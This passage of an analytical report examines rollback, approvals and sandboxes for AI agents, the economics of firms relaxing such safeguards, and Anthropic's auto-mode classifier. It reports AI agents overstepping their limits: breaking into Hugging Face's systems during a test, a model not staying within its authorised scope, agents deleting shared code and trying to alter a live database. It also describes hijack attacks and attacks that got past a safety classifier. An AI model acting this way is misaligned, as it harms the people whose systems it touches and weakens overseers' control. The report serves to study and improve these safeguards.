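
Rollback mattered less in the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, where nothing had broken and only the instructions had changed. At three of the four reversibility ratios, an agent that read the new instructions and undid nothing scored about as well as the one that rolled back, although rollback had the higher overall average, 3.07 to 2.78. The case that rollback improves performance is therefore strongest for long tasks with a reliable check on the result.

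### What rollback leaves behind, and the errors it can cause

AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace, but it doesn't undo network requests or calls to outside services, or restore the state of other running programs. Cordon can cancel a message that is still in its queue, but once the message is sent, it can only record it and help someone put things right. Published data is at least as hard to take back, because other people may already have copied it.

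A rollback can also cause harm by erasing the agent's record of what it has done. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent restored by a current rollback system can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching the same identifier to each retry, so that the bank can ignore duplicates. An agent's model writes the request again from scratch, so the retry may not match the original. Cordon keeps a log of released actions, and after a crash it resends one only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

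Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring none of it. Zhuang and colleagues switched off one part of AgentRewind at a time and reran the 82 tasks with GPT-5.4, which succeeded on 62.2% of them without rollback.

| What the system restored | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Files and conversation, with a note on the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |
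| Conversation only, with a note | 43.9% |

When the system restored only the conversation, the agent kept working with files that no longer matched its record of them. Without the note, the agent was more likely to repeat the approach that had failed.

Wang and colleagues studied how often restoring an agent would have helped by having a language model annotate 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 35 of them, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. These labels are one model's judgement, and a note like AgentRewind's might have helped some of the 56 runs succeed.

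They also found that errors start early and show up late. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the visible failure was another 67% of the run. In a 200-step task, that gap is 134 steps, or 22 minutes of work to discard. Any irreversible action taken during the gap would have been based on the error, and a rollback wouldn't undo it. In 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. For rollback to work, a developer needs to save the agent's state and also check its results before each irreversible step.

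### How often deployed agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models, provides the best available count of irreversible agent actions. About 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public API appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all actions, about 80% had some kind of safeguard, and 73% had a person involved in some way.

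At 0.8%, a 200-step task would contain 1.6 irreversible actions on average, close to the two in the example. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, about 80% of 200-step tasks would contain at least one, compared with 15% of 20-step tasks. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of task. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of all the actions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and a programming agent can work for hours on files that a developer can restore. An agent that answers customers may send something irreversible every few steps.

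The count covers one company's customers and depends on how Anthropic classified each action. It also weights every action equally, whether it misdirects an email or loses a company's only customer list, so a low percentage doesn't mean the expected loss is low.

### Tasks the requirement would slow, and tasks it would rule out

A developer could apply the requirement strictly and forbid every action the agent can't undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *POLAR*. They wrote down by hand how each tool's effects could be reversed. Before the agent changed anything, their system searched for a sequence of actions that would undo the change, and blocked the change if it found none or rated the reversal as too incomplete. They tested the system on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with six models and 150 runs for each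 combination.

The average score rose in eight of the 18 combinations. For the four models that did worst on airline tasks without the rule, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because the rule blocked many of their mistakes. The two strongest models scored lower on airline tasks with the rule, and their retail scores fell by more than half, from 0.455 to 0.213 and from 0.383 to 0.173. Retail customers often want the kind of change that the system refused. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they capture the tasks lost to the strict rule but not its full benefit. All six models were fairly small, but the pattern suggests that a flat ban hurts performance more as agents get better, because a better agent has more correct actions for the ban to block.

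If a person can approve irreversible actions, many of these refusals become delays. The effect then depends on when in the task those actions come.

| Task | Irreversible actions | Likely effect of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software in a sandbox | None until release | A few percent for snapshots |
| Writing and publishing a report | Publication, at the end | One approval |
| Moving a live database | Deleting the old data | Storage for both copies until the checks are complete |
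| Negotiating by email | Every message | An approval for each message, since each depends on the last reply |
| Trading within seconds | Every order | Ruled out, unless the developer accepts a limited loss |

An agent negotiating by email can't save its messages for a single approval at the end, because it needs each reply before it can write the next message. For the same reason, the requirement would slow incident response, where an engineer changes a live system, watches what happens, then decides what to change next. It would also rule out tasks that must finish before a person could answer.

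The break-even rule shows where a developer might accept a limited loss instead. Suppose an approval takes two minutes from someone paid $60 an hour, so it costs $2. If one action in 500 is wrong and the approver catches nine errors out of ten, the approval saves, on average, 0.0018 times the loss it could prevent. It pays for itself when that loss is above about $1,100. An agent could then make smaller payments without approval, and the developer would count each one as a state that is safe to leave. This calculation treats each payment separately, but an agent that has misread one account number could send fifty payments to it within a minute, so the developer also needs a limit on the total.

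## Whether competition would push AI developers to relax the requirement

The requirement burdens an agent mainly by making it wait for people to approve its steps. In the 200-step task described earlier, approvals took six times as long as snapshots. A developer who drops the approvals can therefore sell a faster agent than a rival who keeps them.

Some people expect developers to relax the requirement, because each one gains speed over its rivals while customers and strangers bear much of the damage. Others expect developers to keep it, because customers leave, insurers charge more and courts award damages when an agent destroys something that nobody can restore. Still others think developers would willingly keep it, but only if a rule binds their rivals too. A simple numerical example can produce any of these results, depending on the numbers chosen.

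### Two firms and one requirement

Suppose two firms sell similar agents and both keep the requirement. If only one drops it, customers move to its faster agent, so it gains $10 million and its rival loses $10 million. If both drop it, no customers move and neither gains. Any firm that drops it also has an expected loss of $3 million from damage it can no longer undo. The table shows one firm's result in each case.

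| | Rival keeps the requirement | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps it | 0 | −10 |
| Firm drops it | 7 | −3 |

The firm does better by dropping the requirement whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 0 if the rival keeps the requirement, and −3 instead of −10 if the rival drops it. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop the requirement and end at −3, although both would have had 0 if they had kept it.

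If the loss that a firm bears rises to 12, dropping the requirement alone gives it −2 instead of 0, and dropping it after its rival has done so gives it −12 instead of −10, so both firms keep it. The threshold is a loss of 10, the value of the customers who would move. Only the damage that the firm itself pays for counts toward this threshold. If the damage averages 30 and the firm pays a tenth of it, the firm bears 3 and drops the requirement. It would keep the requirement only if it had to pay more than a third of the damage.

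A regulator could get the same result with a fine. The fine has to average more than 7 to bring a violating firm's total loss above 10. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, each fine has to exceed 14. A rule that binds only one of the firms leaves that firm with a payoff of −10 and its rival with 7.

Firms that compete year after year can sometimes keep the requirement without a rule that forces them to. Suppose each firm keeps it until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that drops it first gets 7 for one year and loses 3 in every later year. If it values each year's money at 90% of the previous year's, the later losses are worth 27 today, far more than the 7. Secrecy weakens this deterrent. At the same 90%, a firm that could hide the change for three years would still lose by it, but a firm that could hide it for four years would come out ahead.

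The example also assumes that speed only moves customers from one firm to the other. If faster agents brought each firm new customers worth 5, both firms would end up with 2 after dropping the requirement, and they would be right to prefer that to 0. Whether everyone else should prefer it depends on how much damage the firms cause without paying for it.

### Why rivals might force the change

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each of n teams is randomly assigned a skill between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures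 how much it minds losing.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The price is a higher chance of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The two effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n).

With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose full safety and the risk disappears. The risk is higher when teams know more about skill. With two teams, µ at 2 and e at 1, it is zero if neither team knows any team's skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both, because a team with a narrow lead then cuts its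 safety to protect that lead.

µ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners, and it probably differs between the parts of a fallback requirement. Dropping approvals saves far more time than dropping snapshots, so the model predicts strong pressure to relax approvals and little to relax snapshots.

An experiment also suggests that a trailing firm would be the first to relax the requirement, although the participants were not running companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often.

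Critics of this kind of model object that its race has one finish line and one winner, whereas firms that sell agents compete every month, and a customer who has lost data can go back to the old supplier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) classify *Racing to the Precipice* as a static game, in which each firm decides once and never responds to its rival. In their own game, two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge.

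Suppose that each firm's profit grows by 20% a year if both race, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm. Two firms that keep pace with safety knowledge then grow by 10% a year instead of 20%. They are better off holding back together if racing would bring a chance of disaster equivalent to more than about 10% a year. For restraint to last, each firm must also resist the temptation to pull ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when the danger is low, either racing or restraint can last at intermediate levels, and only restraint can last at high levels. The one-round example above has no middle range, because a firm gains 10 by dropping the requirement whatever its rival does.

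Fudenberg and Koh's result gives little reassurance about ordinary agent failures. An agent that deletes one customer's database doesn't end every developer's profits, so the shared danger is far too small to hold firms back. The shared danger of a catastrophe could stop firms from giving agents enough freedom to cause one, if they believed the chance was high enough. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy.

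### Why punishment might be enough

In some models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), a firm that ignores safety develops faster but bears the risk alone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out, in which case they refuse the product and the firm earns nothing.

Suppose the market is worth 20, a careful firm spends 1 on precautions, and a careless firm works twice as fast and wins customers in proportion to its speed. Two careful firms earn 9 each. A careless firm competing with a careful one takes two-thirds of the market, worth 13.3, if nobody finds out. Carelessness is no longer more profitable once the chance of discovery passes about one in three. That chance may be high when an agent wipes a customer's files, because the customer will notice. It is lower when the agent leaks a third party's data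 and nobody can trace the leak.

Competition can also raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a theoretical market in which a company supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies pay for the model's mistakes, so an agency that reduces them cuts its costs and takes business from its rivals. As a result, competing agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. This suggests that businesses using agents will be keener to have recoverable endpoints than developers will be to build them. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

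*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to spend considerably on preventing many types of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. One reason is that a firm can't lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $100 million has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million, but the firm's own expected loss is $1 million. Compulsory insurance would make the firm account for the rest, provided that an insurer could cover the full amount and price the risk.

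Customers may also prefer speed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when its programming agent, Claude Code, asked permission before each risky step, users approved 97% of the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking before it ran shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. These customers were unlikely to punish a developer for asking less often. But the figures measure impatience with prompts, and are no evidence that anyone wanted to lose the ability to undo the agent's actions.

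### Why a binding rule might be necessary

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one firm can achieve alone. In the model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

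| Who holds back | Research share at the other labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One lab | 35% | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | none left | 6% |

A lab that holds back alone achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. In Gan's model, the gap arises because a racing lab needs a larger benefit to justify delay. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month's delay if it lowered the accumulated danger by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing lab would require 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because a racing lab ignores the danger to its rivals, and 7.5 because it fears losing the commercial prize.

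These numbers are illustrative and don't measure any real lab. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. At a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. The model also concerns the speed of development, which is probably harder to police than recoverable endpoints. An inspector can buy an agent, give it a task and see whether it deletes something without a copy, but a lab's use of its own computers is hard to see from outside.

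Governments haven't passed such a rule for agents. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company committed to internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. A company could honour all four commitments and still sell agents that act without a fallback.

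Audits may also achieve less than they appear to. In Gan's model, when every lab must raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs race faster, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. An agent developer could similarly respond to better snapshots by giving the agent riskier work.

The firms' leaders have asked for a measure that would apply to all of them. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms. A fallback requirement could do the same if it demanded certified systems that small developers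 can't afford. In Tsoy's model, a strict safety minimum lowers profits and may drive a supplier out of the market.

A rule also has to cover the firms that would undercut it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build AI with general abilities. Agents are easy to sell across borders, but a country can still regulate those sold to its residents, wherever the developer is. Firms could try to set the rule among themselves, but Gan notes that joint standards may raise antitrust concerns.

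### What agent products now do

Researchers have seldom built rollback into agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27, or 6%, included any way to roll back decisions that relied on that information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. By comparison, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably didn't miss much of it. They call the counts scoping estimates, and the counts cover research, not products. The shortage doesn't show that competition led developers to drop rollback, since a developer can't relax a requirement it never adopted.

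Claude Code is a better test because Anthropic did relax its default. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent needed approval before every file change and shell command. From 14 August, new sessions on most plans started in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. The second model is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

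Anthropic justified the change with a test on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester refused it. They gave the classifier the same commands.

| Who reviewed the command | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 | 89.0% |
| Both, if either could stop it | 943 | 89.6% |

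The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With q this low in the break-even rule, and one action in 500 wrong as in the earlier example, a two-minute approval pays for itself only when the loss exceeds about $7,400, up from $1,100. People who catch so little probably spend only seconds on each request. A five-second glance costs 8 cents and pays for itself when the loss exceeds about $300. A classifier that catches 89% and costs a cent pays for itself above about $6.

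Anthropic designed this comparison and sells the product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The test also measured people who were answering a stream of requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections are matters of taste, but the difference suggests that a developer could also have improved human review by asking less often.

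Competition on speed or on safety could explain the change. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), a gain in speed that would attract a rival's customers. However, the users who chose auto mode may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic also presents the classifier as safer than both manual review and competing products. In tests that it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.8% succeeded against an OpenAI model with a similar reviewer. Anthropic used safety as a selling point, as the argument from punishment predicts.

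The classifier lacks a fallback for its own mistakes. Claude Code saves checkpoints that a user can return to, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that they cover only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, not changes made to files by shell commands. The user no longer sees most of those commands before they run, so protection against a harmful one depends on the classifier and on whatever copies the user keeps. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

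Manual approval is still the default for organisations that Anthropic has set up to handle US health records, and for automated runs, in which the software refuses any action that needs an approval nobody has given. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole company. These exceptions fit Tsoy's prediction that businesses using an agent will want more protection than its supplier provides by default.

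OpenAI put more weight on confinement. In mid-2026, its programming agent Codex ran by default without network access, in a sandbox that usually covered only the current project, according to OpenAI's documentation. Codex asked for approval before going beyond those limits, and the requests went to the user unless the user chose an AI reviewer, according to OpenAI's guide to the settings. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a stricter boundary for its own staff, with a compulsory sandbox and a limited list of network destinations, but a looser approval rule, with the AI reviewer switched on. A sandbox comes closer to a recoverable endpoint than an approval does because it limits how far damage can spread, but it doesn't restore files that the agent overwrites inside it.

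### Pausing training and withholding a model

People also cite other decisions that developers made in 2026 as evidence about competition. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is similar to that in the two-firm example, where a firm that holds back alone loses 10.

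OpenAI and Anthropic both showed restraint over the summer. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the same month, disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

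None of these decisions required recoverable endpoints. A pause in training delays the next model but does not change the agents already on sale. Withholding a model keeps one product off the market while customers keep using the others. A fallback requirement changes what every agent may do at each step. In August, Anthropic disclosed its training pause and also stopped asking most Claude Code users for routine approvals, which shows how separate decisions about training are from decisions about what agents may do.

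The pauses show that a developer will sometimes accept a delay that its rivals may not share. Both came after agents had attacked real organisations, when developers expected unusually high losses. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most relevant case because an agent that exceeds its authority may take irreversible steps that nobody approved. Releasing the model with tighter limits on its actions would have been a more direct test, but OpenAI held it back.

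### What relaxing the requirement on evidence would take

Regulators let twin-engine airliners fly farther from airports once there was a known failure rate, a minimum service record and an authority that could withdraw permission. A similar procedure for agents would begin with approvals and snapshots on every segment and relax them for one type of task at a time.

Answering this would require a failure rate per task, meaning the share of tasks in which the agent causes unrequested, irreversible harm. Anthropic has published something close to this. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. The rate across all sessions depends on how many are flagged. If the systems flag one session in 1,000, the rate in auto mode is about 2.4 in 100,000, and if they flag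 one in 20, it is about 1.2 in 1,000. The two groups may also have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

Lists of incidents also don't show how often things go wrong. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, for example, includes deleted branches of shared code and an attempt to alter a live database, but calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks that went right.

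A popular agent could quickly build up the minimum record, but the record would be hard to interpret. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one task in 10,000 ends in unrecoverable harm, a developer needs about 30,000 consecutive tasks without such harm. The agent has to stay the same throughout, but Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.205 in mid-July 2026 to at least 2.1.302 in late November, an average of about three versions every four days, and the models behind it also changed. Someone would have to decide which changes restart the count, and no regulator or industry body appears to have set such a rule or a minimum record for agents.

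A clean record is also weak evidence of safety against attackers, who adapt to whatever the agent does. The 720 failed attacks on Claude Code came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If each scenario counts as one test, the result rules out only success rates above about 4%, with 95% confidence, and only for attacks of the same kind. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found attacks that got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier still missed 7% of the attacks in Apollo's tests.

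Outside testers exist, but Anthropic hired them and decided what to do with the results. It announced the new default on 7 August and began switching users a week later, without needing any authority to approve the evidence. The White House accord promises outside auditors but doesn't require companies to publish their findings, and nobody can force a company to restore a fallback if its record gets worse. An insurer could do some of this enforcement without a new law, by raising its price or refusing cover to a developer that had relaxed the requirement too far, but it would need the failure rate per task to set a price.
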